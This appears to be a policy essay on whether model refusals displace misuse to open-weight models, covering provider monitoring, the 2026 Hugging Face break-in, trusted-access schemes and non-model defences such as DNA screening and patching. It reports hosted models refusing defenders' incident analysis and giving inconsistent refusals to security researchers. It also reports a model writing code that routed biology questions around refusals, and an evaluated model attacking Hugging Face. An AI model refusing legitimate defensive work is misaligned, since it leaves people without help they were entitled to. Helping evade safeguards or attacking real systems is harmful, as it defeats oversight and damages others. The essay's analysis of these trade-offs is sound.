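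Monitoring also happens on a much larger scale than these investigations. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its Transparency Hub (2026). It also sent 15,079 reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse cases, most of them because uploaded images matched known ones. When someone alters such images with a model running on their own computer, no provider checks the images, so no report is sent.

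Anthropic (2026) had banned 1.45 million accounts in the previous six months. The eightfold rise in bans doesn't mean misuse grew eightfold, because one operation can open thousands of accounts and Anthropic also bans people for using Claude from unsupported countries.

### Is a watched attempt safer than a displaced one?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt at misuse on a hosted model has a 10% chance of success if nobody intervenes, and that the provider's monitoring leads someone to stop 60% of the attempts that would have succeeded. The chance of success is then 4%. Suppose also that the chance is 6% on a weaker local model that nobody monitors. If refusals on the hosted model send every misuser to the local one, they raise the chance of success by half.

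Refusal still does better if fewer than two-thirds of the refused users switch and the rest give up, because the average risk then falls below 4%. It also does better if the provider's monitoring is weak. If monitoring stops only 20% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, tolerating attempts leaves a risk of 8%, which is higher than the risk under refusal even if everyone switches.

No published figures show how often monitoring leads to someone stopping an attempt. Anthropic's cases give reason to doubt that this happens often enough to justify allowing dangerous requests. A customer of another reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. Anthropic could ban the account later but could not take back the draft. In the chikungunya case, Claude wrote much of the code that sent biology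 questions elsewhere, because the developers described the task as reducing unnecessary refusals.

Monitoring works better when a project takes months and the model's help at each step is small. Anthropic learned more about the chikungunya platform after the operator returned, including that the research had moved beyond a funding proposal. But a company cannot raid a laboratory or arrest anyone, so what it learns prevents harm only if a government acts on it.

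A provider can refuse requests and still monitor for misuse. The chikungunya investigation started from a blocked request, so a refusal can itself alert the provider, but only if the user tries the hosted model at least once. People who expect a refusal and start with a local model never trigger that alert.

In another of Anthropic's cases, a researcher planned experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Filters on the stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and exchanged thousands of messages with them over several weeks. Anthropic judged the models' help limited and mostly clerical. The filters had displaced the researcher to less capable models that Anthropic could still monitor.

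This is better than losing the user entirely, but it depends on the user preferring the weaker hosted model to a downloaded one. Open-weight models have probably already overtaken both of these models, so a researcher with suitable hardware has less and less reason to stay.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, attackers broke into Hugging Face by uploading a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's servers. They stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The log of the attack held more than 17,000 events, and Hugging Face wanted AI models to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys.

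CBS News and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* name the hosted models that refused this work as Claude Opus and Fable, but Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't identify them. With GLM-5.2, the staff finished an analysis in hours and said it would usually take days.

At the time, Hugging Face did not know whether the attacker was using a hosted model or an open-weight one. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the incident had happened during an evaluation of its own models. The attack therefore isn't an example of a misuser switching to open weights, although the defenders did switch to them.

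Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, warns against drawing strong conclusions from the case. Nobody gave the same evidence to several models under controlled conditions, so it is unclear how much GLM-5.2 contributed or how often hosted models refuse this kind of work. Hugging Face also had the hardware and staff to run a large model at short notice, whereas a hospital that met the same refusal might have had no substitute ready.

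Hugging Face advised other defenders to prepare for an attack by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. It added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly advises against assuming that investigation tools will accept real attack material.

Clement Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, wrote that all defenders need more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told CNA that restricting defenders while attackers have capable models puts defenders at a disadvantage. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Baird, agreed that the restrictions were helping Chinese competitors, but thought American companies should keep their safeguards and change who gets access.

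### Researchers who leave, and trusted access

Some security researchers had a similar problem in their ordinary work, which can involve the same requests an attacker could send. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, told the French technology site Begeek that asking an AI model to exploit a bug can be an essential step in confirming that the bug is real and worth fixing.

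The developers' main answer is trusted access, which at Anthropic includes a Cyber Verification Program. In two of Anthropic's five cases, researchers redesigned toxins with mainly medical aims, and its filter let most of this work through by design. After these cases, Anthropic came to a similar view on biology, and it now thinks that checking users is the only safe way to offer the most advanced capabilities in that field.

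Several researchers complained about how these schemes work. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, described inconsistent answers and limits that seemed to change almost daily, even inside the programmes. He said this pushes serious researchers towards local models such as GLM, which they can use without approval. An anonymous researcher at a smartphone component maker found that, outside Anthropic's programme, its tools were almost useless for anything related to security. Mark Dowd, a well-known security researcher, objected to large private companies deciding alone what security work is acceptable.

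These are the views of a few people, and security specialists who are content with the schemes have less reason to speak up. But inconsistency is a serious fault in a tool for emergencies, and so is delay. OpenAI announced Hugging Face's admission to its scheme only after Hugging Face had reconstructed the attack with GLM-5.2. Access can also depend on nationality. After the US government restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June, Fable 5 returned to general use on 1 July, but Mythos 5 reopened only to approved American organisations.

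Better vetting would not bring every user back to monitored models. Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of the security company CrowdFense, uses leading hosted models to work out how software functions, but prefers local ones for finding flaws and writing exploits. He worries that an undisclosed flaw could leak from a provider's servers or end up in the provider's training data. Like Hugging Face, he would have a reason to use local models even if hosted ones never refused his requests.

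Wider admission also makes approved accounts easier for criminals to obtain, and sellers on criminal forums already advertise them. Commey suggests an emergency mode for identified incident responders. Each approval would cover a single case, responders would work in an isolated workspace with logs that nobody could secretly alter, and the provider would review the work afterwards. This would preserve monitoring while letting a company under attack work quickly. But the provider would have to approve people before an emergency and check that an attacker could not get in with stolen passwords.

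Mistaken bans also harm legitimate users. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against account bans and overturned 42,000 bans, about one for every ten appeals. These reversals are a tiny share of all bans, but many people who lose an account may open one elsewhere and never appeal.

### The open letter and Anthropic's answer

Technology companies published their open letter defending open weights eight days after Hugging Face's disclosure. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) attributes the campaign to the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3, while the Trump administration was considering action against open models. The letter had 25 signatories on its first day, 24 July (Lichtenberg, 2026), 77 by the time Anthropic replied on 27 July (PPC Land), and more than 270 by 3 August.

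Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that altered versions of a published model are hard to trace or reverse. But the signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also think relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, because outsiders may be unable to tell when one has failed.

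Hugging Face's experience supports the claim that defenders need capable models they can control, but it doesn't show that every such model should be public, since a developer could give vetted defenders a private copy. The letter doesn't measure whether open weights help defenders more than attackers. Many signatories sell chips, hosting or products built on open models, although Google and OpenAI signed while selling mostly closed ones, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes.

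Anthropic did not sign, and in its reply Dario Amodei used biology to dispute the idea that wide access favours defenders. He fears that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He wanted developers to settle such questions by rigorous testing before release.

Amodei and the signatories could both be right about different kinds of misuse. A defender who uses a model to find a software flaw can often use the same model to fix it, but a model that helps design a vaccine cannot manufacture it or run the clinical trials.

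Amodei also denied wanting a ban on open weights. In a passage quoted by The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*, he wrote that a ban on American companies using Chinese models would achieve little "because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Such a ban would have stopped Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 but left criminals free to download it.

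### Who finds a substitute first?

To work out who gains when a developer withholds a model, Commey divides the people affected into determined attackers, opportunistic misusers and defenders. If the developer withholds the model, members of each group find an adequate substitute at a rate of λ per year, so their average wait is 1/λ years. The chance that someone still has no substitute after *t* years is exp(−λ*t*).

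Releasing the model gives everyone a capability worth *q* immediately. It adds nothing for people who would have had a substitute by then anyway, so the expected gain at time *t* is:

added capability = *q* × exp(−λ*t*)

The table applies this after one year. The top row uses Commey's baseline rates and sets *q* to 1 for both groups. The other two rows are Commey's own examples.

| | Attackers' λ and *q* | Defenders' λ and *q* | Added for attackers | Added for defenders |
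|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers substitute faster | 0.95 and 1 | 0.70 and 1 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Defenders substitute faster | 0.2 and 1 | 1.5 and 1 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Attackers substitute faster and gain more from the model | 2 and 5 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

In the top row, 61% of attackers would have a substitute after a year of restriction, compared with only 50% of defenders. Restriction therefore gives attackers an advantage whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do. The bottom row shows that release can still help attackers more than defenders if the model is much more useful for attack.

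Opportunistic misusers barely look for substitutes, so their λ is close to zero and releasing a model gives them almost all of *q*. In Commey's account, this is a strong reason to restrict a model even when determined attackers can easily replace it.

The model assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. Open-weight releases break this assumption because they reach everyone at once, as Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 did. Whichever side can deploy the released model faster benefits first, and Hugging Face could deploy it much faster than most defenders.

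### How likely is a head start?

Some developers give a model to selected defenders before releasing it widely. This produces an exclusive head start only if the defenders put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate of μ per year, attackers substitute at rate λ and the private period lasts τ years, Commey's formula for the chance of success is:

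P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ))

The fraction μ/(μ + λ) is the chance that defenders finish before attackers find a substitute, however long that takes. The bracketed term is the chance that defenders finish or attackers find a substitute before the public release.

If defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5) and attackers need three months (λ = 4), a one-year private period gives a 1/9 × (1 − exp(−4.5)), or about 0.11, chance of a head start. Making the private period endless would raise the chance only to 1/9, because attackers would usually find a substitute first. Quicker repairs would help far more. If defenders also needed only three months (μ = 4), the chance would be about 0.50 with the same one-year period.

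If attackers waited six months on average, λ would be 2. Commey warns against estimating this wait from the lag between closed and open-weight models, because a model's release date is not the date when a particular group can use it effectively. Some attackers may get access sooner through stolen accounts, and others may wait months for suitable hardware.

The formula also treats protection as a single event, although thousands of organisations install a repair at different times. Early access can still be useful without a head start, because a repair that arrives after attacks begin can protect everyone the attackers have not yet reached.

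### When removable safeguards still pay

Commey assumes that determined attackers can remove any safeguard from an open-weight model. Including one is still worthwhile if it deters enough opportunistic misuse to outweigh the inconvenience to everyone else. Leaving aside permanent losses, the condition is:

δ*m* > β*fd* + lost benefits

Here *m* is the yearly harm from opportunistic misuse, and δ is the share the safeguard deters. The model provides defensive capability *d*, the safeguard obstructs a share *f* of it, and β is the value of each unit of defence. The lost benefits are those unrelated to defence, such as convenience for ordinary users.

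Commey's baseline values give δ*m* = 0.62 × 0.62, or about 0.38. If β is 1, the loss from obstruction is 0.13 × 1.5, or about 0.20, and the other lost benefits are 0.06. The safeguard therefore has a net benefit of about 0.13 units a year. It would break even if it deterred 41% of opportunistic misuse, so it could be worth including even if it failed to stop most casual misusers.

The safeguard becomes harmful on balance when there is little casual misuse to deter or when it obstructs defenders too often. Doubling *f* to 0.26 would be enough, because it would raise the total harm to 0.45. A developer therefore has to measure both how much misuse its refusals deter and how often they obstruct legitimate work.

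### Four ways to release a model

Commey then compared four release policies in a fuller version of the model, using 2,048 combinations of assumed values. The table shows the share of combinations in which each policy did best and how those shares changed when Commey let the values vary more widely.

| Policy | Best in the main test | Best with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model hosted or restricted | 18.3% | 32.3% |
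| Give it to selected defenders, then publish the weights | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Publish the weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Publish the weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These percentages depend strongly on the ranges of values Commey chose, so they are not the probabilities that each policy is right. *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a single-author preprint, uses values chosen to illustrate the arguments, not estimated from data. Each policy does best under some of these values.

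In the main test, keeping the model restricted was best in only 2.5% of combinations when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, but in 38.2% when it was in the highest quarter. The speed at which determined attackers find substitutes made less difference. The share of combinations in which restriction was best fell from 25.3% when that speed was in its lowest quarter to 12.9% when it was in its highest. On these assumptions, whether to restrict the model depends more on the people who would never look for another model than on those who would.

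Commey sets opportunistic misuse of a restricted model at 4% of the level under minimally restricted release, but includes no separate term for what a provider learns from monitoring and passes on to a government, so the comparison leaves out part of monitoring's value. Adding that term would strengthen the case for hosted models, but a higher estimate of the legitimate work that refusals prevent would weaken it. Providers are well placed to publish the missing figures, including how often they block legitimate security work and how long an approved defender waits for an exception.

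## What reduces misuse when the misuser can always change models?

A safeguard on one model doesn't affect people who have switched to another, but some measures work whichever model they use. Demand-side measures reduce people's desire or reason to misuse AI, as treatment does for addiction. Downstream controls put a barrier at a later step of the harmful act, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

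The break-even account shows why displacement does not undo these measures. With *N* attempts, total harm is:

total harm = *N* × (*s* × hA + *x* × hB)

A safeguard on product A changes *s*, the share of attempts that get through, and *x*, the share that move to product B. A demand-side measure reduces *N*, the number of attempts, and a downstream control reduces hA and hB, the average harm per attempt on each product. In the invented case where few people gave up, a safeguard raised total harm from 1,000 units to 1,100. If a campaign had first dissuaded 20% of typical misusers, the total would have been 880. Adding a downstream control that stopped half of the remaining harm would have cut it to 440, regardless of how many people had switched.

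### Treating opioid dependence

Doctors treat opioid dependence with methadone or buprenorphine, long-acting opioids that prevent withdrawal and reduce craving. In 2021, Santo and colleagues reviewed the treatment's effect on deaths, drawing on 15 randomised trials with 3,852 people and 36 cohort studies with 749,634, according to the NHS's *Association of Opioid Agonist Treatment With All-Cause Mortality*. Patients in treatment died less than half as often as those not in treatment (risk ratio 0.47), according to The Carlat Report's *Opioid agonist treatment and decreased mortality*.

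*Suboxone*, a history of a widely used buprenorphine medicine, suggests two reasons for the fall in deaths. Patients no longer take illegal opioids that may contain an unknown amount of fentanyl, and buprenorphine slows breathing less than similar medicines. The protection *Suboxone* describes doesn't depend on what dealers or drug companies sell. A patient who might have moved from OxyContin to heroin has less reason to buy either.

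Nearly all the people in the review were in cohort studies, which did not assign treatment at random. People who enter treatment and stay may be healthier or more determined to recover, so the medicines may not account for the whole difference.

The protection also lasts only as long as the treatment. Potts, summarising the same review for a medical website, reports that the death rate was six times higher in the four weeks after patients stopped, and twice as high for the rest of their time off treatment. *Methadone vs Buprenorphine-Naloxone in Opioid Overdose Survivors* found that people who started treatment after an overdose dropped out at high rates. Of 5,182 people who stopped taking either medicine, 52 overdosed and 14 died between the second and fifth day after their last dose.

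Treatment has reached too few people to end the opioid crisis, and *The impact of opioid agonist treatment delivered in different settings* (2021) still describes access as limited. But treatment's effect on deaths is much better established than any benefit from changing the OxyContin pill.

People misuse AI for many reasons, few of them medical, so no treatment reduces AI misuse the way methadone reduces heroin use. The closest equivalents try to change what people believe about an act, or offer them help, before they commit it.

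### Advertisements for would-be attackers

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Services called booters sell these attacks for about $10 to $20 a month, often to young people who want to knock opponents out of online games. Customers need little technical skill and can easily switch to another booter, much as a chatbot user can switch to another model.

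From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google search advertisements that appeared when people in the UK searched for terms related to booters. The advertisements warned that the attacks were illegal and linked to a page that described the consequences for victims and attackers and suggested legal ways to pursue the same interests. In January 2018 the advertisements appeared about 12,700 times and drew 517 clicks.

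Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, measured the effect with decoy servers that recorded attacks passing through them. The decoys recorded the victims' locations but not the attackers'. Collier and colleagues assumed that attackers and victims were usually in the same country, since players tend to attack one another.

During 2017, attacks grew in both the UK and the United States, with trend-line slopes of 3.2 and 5.3 respectively. While the advertisements ran, the American slope rose to 6.8 and the British one fell to −0.1. If the British slope had risen in proportion to the American one, it would have been about 4.1. British attacks began growing again in August, about two months after the campaign ended. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), by Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, puts the cost of the advertisements at only a few thousand pounds.

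This is a striking result for so little money, but it comes from one campaign in one country. A British court also sentenced a teenager for his part in a large booter service the same week the advertisements began. Collier and colleagues found that British attacks fell by 20% after the sentencing, while American attacks did not clearly fall. That drop lasted only three weeks, so the sentencing can't explain why British attacks stayed flat for six months.

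The assumption about where attackers are located also matters. One booter's records show that only 48% of attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands. If the British share was similar, about half of the attackers never saw the advertisements, and attacks from within the UK must have fallen considerably to keep the total flat. This is possible, but it makes the full effect harder to believe.

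Collier and colleagues think the advertisements worked mainly on newcomers. Many booter customers believe the attacks are harmless and more or less legal, and the warning contradicted this just as they were looking for a service. Existing users may have ignored it.

Later campaigns have not clearly repeated the success. In *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023) studied seven police campaigns in six European countries in 2021 and 2022. Using more than two million recorded attacks, they compared changes in attacks in those countries with changes in six similar countries without campaigns. The results were mixed, and they concluded that the campaigns were not clearly effective in the short term.

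The later campaigns differed from the first. The last set of advertisements also covered hacking and software for controlling other people's computers, so the message was less specific. In Norway, Google ended the campaign early because it believed the advertisements broke its rules. The Dutch police had chosen messages partly by how many people clicked on them, and Moneva and Leukfeldt warn that the message with the most clicks isn't necessarily the one that changes behaviour.

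### Closing the services

Police have also targeted the supply of booters, and researchers could observe what customers did next. The table combines results from Collier and colleagues with those of Vu and colleagues, who studied the largest operation.

| Measure | Effect on attacks | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| A hacking forum closes its market for booters, October 2016 | down 30% worldwide | 13 weeks |
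| NCA advertisements, December 2017 to June 2018 | growth stops in the UK only | 7 or 8 months |
| Police close the largest booter, April 2018 | down 21% worldwide | 3 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 web addresses, December 2018 | down 32% worldwide | 10 weeks |
| Police seize 49 web addresses, December 2022 | down 20–40% worldwide | at most 6 weeks |
| Police seize 13 more, May 2023 | little change | – |

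When police closed one booter, attacks through others rose. Over half of the sites seized in December 2022 came back at new addresses, typically within a day. Visits to the new addresses were 80–90% lower, but the number of attacks worldwide recovered within weeks, evidently because customers had found other services or methods.

Closing many services at once worked better than closing one, probably because customers could not find a working replacement. Smaller booters sometimes collapsed under the sudden demand. An uncensored AI service that runs on its own servers could fail in the same way, but a downloaded model has no web address for police to seize and does not slow down when more people use it.

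In the 2022 operation, the NCA also set up fake booters. People looking for a replacement who registered on one later saw a warning, and police visited a few of them. The aim was to make every remaining service look risky. Police could do the same with fake "uncensored" services for writing malware. Forum users already complain about sellers who cheat them. Vu and colleagues note that police-run services raise questions about entrapment and unintended harm. An AI version would need particular care because many people have lawful reasons for wanting a model without refusals.

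### Warnings and a helpline

In February 2021, Pornhub began showing a warning to users in the UK who entered search terms associated with child sexual abuse material. In March 2022 it added a chatbot with prewritten answers. Both told users that such material is illegal and directed them to Stop It Now, an anonymous helpline run by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child protection charity. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) examined the project for the organisations behind it, using data up to August 2023.

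The share of searches that triggered a warning fell significantly over the project. About 82% of the browsing sessions with a warning had only one. In a small number of sessions (5,637), users kept searching despite repeated warnings. Most people whose first action was a prohibited search stayed on the site after the warning and watched legal videos.

The site switched off the chatbot for most of July 2023, so the evaluation could compare three Julys. Out of every 100,000 searches, 101 led to warnings in July 2021, before the chatbot existed, 80 in July 2022, when it was running, and 88 in July 2023, when it was mostly off. If the chatbot had caused the whole fall, the rate should have returned to 101. The difference between 88 and 80, about 8%, is a better estimate of what the chatbot added to the written warning, although the warning's wording had also changed by then.

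The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times but received only 1,656 requests for information, or about one for every 1,700 appearances. The charity traced 68 calls and online chats, from 46 people, to the project. Scanlan and colleagues found that some conversations with the chatbot went badly, and they recommend connecting users to a human adviser sooner. A cheap message may still be worthwhile if it prevents even one person from abusing a child, but the evaluation did not measure abuse.

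There were no data from before the first warning, so nobody knows how much the warning itself reduced searches. The figures also count sessions, so one person could appear several times. Someone who stopped after one warning may have gone to another site or learned which words to avoid. A single ambiguous search also does not establish that the person wanted illegal material.

Experiments with warning banners have also had mixed results. Moneva and Leukfeldt cite one in which some banners halved visits to a pornography site that advertised "barely legal" content. In experiments on computer intrusions, banners seemed to shorten break-ins but did not reduce their number. Some of those intruders may have been automated programs, which no warning would deter.

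### Trying this with AI users

When a model refuses a request, the company can also warn the user that the act is a crime and link to a helpline. Many chatbots already do something similar for users who mention suicide. But there seems to be no published evaluation comparable to the reThink study that tests such messages on people trying to misuse AI.

A company could test warnings by giving half of refused users an ordinary refusal and the other half a refusal with a warning, then counting how many in each group tried again within a week. This would miss anyone who switched models. Search advertisements would show the warning to people who leave a chatbot to look for a tool that "undresses" photographs. Researchers could run the advertisements in randomly chosen regions and compare reports of fake sexual images from schools and helplines there with those from other regions. Those reports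 would include images made with any tool.

Some companies also report users to the police. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI said that human reviewers may do this when they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. In February 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had banned the account of a person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Staff had discussed telling the police months earlier, but the company decided that the account did not meet its threshold for doing so.

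A dangerous person who is banned from one model can switch to another, but the police can still intervene after the switch. However, it is hard to choose whom to report. If one flagged user in 1,000 is planning an attack, a company that reports every flagged user sends police to 999 harmless people for every attacker, including novelists and worried relatives. Frequent reports might also drive users who are considering violence to local models, where nobody would notice them.

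### Who might listen

Warnings seem most likely to work on people who are curious, impulsive or young, especially if they don't realise that an act is illegal or how much it hurts the victim. These people may include a teenager who makes a fake nude image of a classmate, or someone who asks a chatbot for malware to see whether it will comply.

Advertisements are much less likely to deter people who know exactly what they are doing. Collier and colleagues cite research in which publicity about harsh sentences seemed to increase sales on illegal online drug markets. A state hacker works on government orders, and a ransomware gang has already accepted the risk of prison. Better security and arrests are more relevant to these groups than advertisements.

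A campaign may therefore reduce total harm only modestly, even if it reaches many people. In the earlier example, 900 casual misusers did one unit of harm each and 100 skilled ones did 50 each. A campaign that dissuaded half of the casual misusers would reduce the number of misusers by 45%, but total harm by only 7.6%.

This calculation leaves out what the casual misusers might do later. Police concentrate on denial-of-service attacks partly because they see such attacks as a first step into more serious crime. The Dutch police and justice ministry run Hack_Right, a programme that steers young hackers towards legal work. If programmes like this succeed, organised groups will have fewer skilled recruits in a few years, although that benefit is hard to measure.

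### Screening orders for DNA

Someone who wants to make a virus needs physical material as well as instructions. Many laboratories order DNA from manufacturers, which can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening blocks the step between a design and the laboratory work, and it applies equally to a customer who got help from a hosted model, a downloaded one or a textbook.

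Much of this screening is voluntary. Large manufacturers follow a shared protocol through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. In 2024 the US government published a framework that made buying from companies that screen a condition of federal research funding, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act.

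Voluntary screening of DNA orders has serious gaps. In 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, 36 of which supplied them. Even if most companies improve, a customer can switch to one that has not, just as a misuser can switch models. Machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory may eventually remove the need for a supplier.

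DNA synthesis differs from AI models in important ways, however. A DNA company has to deliver a physical product to an address, which leaves a record, and a law can cover every company that sells in a country. Companies can also improve their screening after a weakness becomes known. In 2025, Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI-designed versions of dangerous proteins could get past screening software. After the makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The update applied to every later order at the companies that installed it, unlike a correction to an open-weight model.

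Attempted attacks are so rare that nobody can say how many screening has prevented. The argument for screening is that a novice with a permissive model still has to obtain the material, and refusing to supply it has the same effect regardless of the model's output.

### Repairing software faster

AI models can help attackers find a software flaw and write a program to exploit it, but the program fails if the victim has already patched the flaw. Faster patching therefore protects the victim whether the attacker uses Claude, switches to GLM-5.3 or is a human expert working without AI.

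Governments have begun to set deadlines for dealing with security flaws. Since 2021, a US directive has required civilian federal agencies to repair, normally within a few weeks, flaws that attackers are known to be using. From 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report such flaws within 24 hours of learning about them. Their broader duty to provide security updates begins in December 2027.

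Security updates protect only the systems that install them. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, and it disrupted hospitals across England that had not installed the update or were using unsupported versions. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws on the US government's list of those known to be exploited, counting from when a fix became available.

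A simple model shows why this delay matters more as attackers get faster. If half of the remaining machines install the repair every *H* days, the share still exposed after *t* days is:

share exposed = 0.5^(*t*/*H*)

| | Attack after 60 days | Attack after 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| Half repaired every 55 days | 47% | 92% |
| Half repaired every 14 days | 5% | 71% |

If an AI model lets attackers strike in one week instead of two months, the number of exposed machines nearly doubles at the slower rate of patching. Even the faster organisations would leave 71% of machines exposed. In Epoch AI's tests, GLM-5.3 turned patches for the Firefox browser into working attacks, which suggests that attackers will often be that quick. Automatic updates would help much more than asking every organisation to patch faster, though a hospital may be unable to restart a scanner or test an update at short notice.

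Patching a flaw removes that route for every attacker, but it can also displace attacks to other flaws or less careful victims. It does nothing against a fraudster who persuades an employee to hand over a password. Companies need other barriers against that kind of fraud, such as a second check before they pay a new account.

### Removing images and stopping payments

Making a fake sexual image causes part of the harm, and sharing it causes much of the rest. A duty to remove images targets the sharing. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required online platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to remove copies.

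The victim doesn't need to know which model produced the image. But the duty starts only after the victim has found the image and complained, and by then classmates or colleagues may have saved it. Offenders can also move to a foreign website that ignores the law, or share images in a private group where the victim never sees them. It is too early to tell how far the duty has reduced the harm.

Payment companies can act earlier by refusing to serve the sellers of images or tools. The best evidence again comes from booters. After PayPal closed accounts linked to them, only 11% of one large booter's former PayPal customers switched to paying it in Bitcoin, even though having to switch was a small obstacle. But some of the others may have bought from a competitor, and Collier and colleagues think the booter probably stayed profitable until police arrested its operators.

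In May 2025, after pressure from payment companies, the model-sharing site Civitai banned image-generating models made to depict real people. Two months later, *404 Media* reported that users had reposted more than 5,000 of these models on Hugging Face. The models were free, so cutting off payment to one site did not stop people from distributing them. Payment blocks should work better against sellers who charge for each image, such as those who advertised on criminal forums in 2023, because they need a steady way to collect money from customers with little technical skill.

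Search engines and app stores can obstruct the same customers. The NCA sent Google at least 25 requests to remove booters from its results between April and August 2024, and Vu and colleagues found that booters had almost disappeared from search engines. This would have made it harder for a curious teenager to start using a booter, though someone who already knew its address could still use it.

### Banning a whole category of tools

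Unlike a safeguard on one image generator, a law can also apply to its competitors. From 2 December 2026, the EU bans AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The bans are part of a package of changes to the AI Act, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, 2026). For practices it already prohibited, the Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

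Under the ban, a company that complies does not lose users to a competitor that is allowed to offer the same function. In this respect the ban resembles West Germany's rule on anti-theft devices for cars. It also gives hosting sites, app stores and payment companies a clear reason to refuse a tool, without having to decide case by case whether it is acceptable.

The ban will be hardest to enforce against anonymous sellers outside the EU and people who run models at home. Users can adapt many general-purpose image generators to depict a particular person, so authorities will have to decide when a developer has done enough to prevent this. A developer's licence is a weak substitute for enforcement. *Beyond the Binary* gives the example of Meta, whose licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models but allegedly did not stop the Chinese military from using them.

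Some laws can apply to people who possess a tool as well as the companies that supply it. In February 2025 the British government announced plans to make it a crime to possess AI tools designed to produce child sexual abuse material, with a sentence of up to five years. Police who seize a computer could then act on the downloaded model, even if they can't establish who made it. Such a rule suits tools with no lawful purpose, but a ban on possessing any model that can write malware would also cover the models that security researchers use every day.

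A serious objection to all these measures is that they are slow and leave gaps. Lawmakers need years to agree on a rule, and suppliers often get more time to comply. The EU's duty to provide security updates begins three years after the law entered into force. Methadone has been available for decades and still doesn't reach most people who could benefit. By contrast, a developer can change a filter on a hosted model in a day, and that filter may be the only barrier for a person acting on impulse.

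The delay is a good reason to keep model safeguards while governments and companies build other defences. *Beyond the Binary* likewise recommends pairing openness with investment in "public and institutional readiness". Restrictions on closed models can give hospitals a few more months to install security patches and DNA synthesis companies time to update their screening. The patches and screening still work against people who use an equally capable model once it is available to download.
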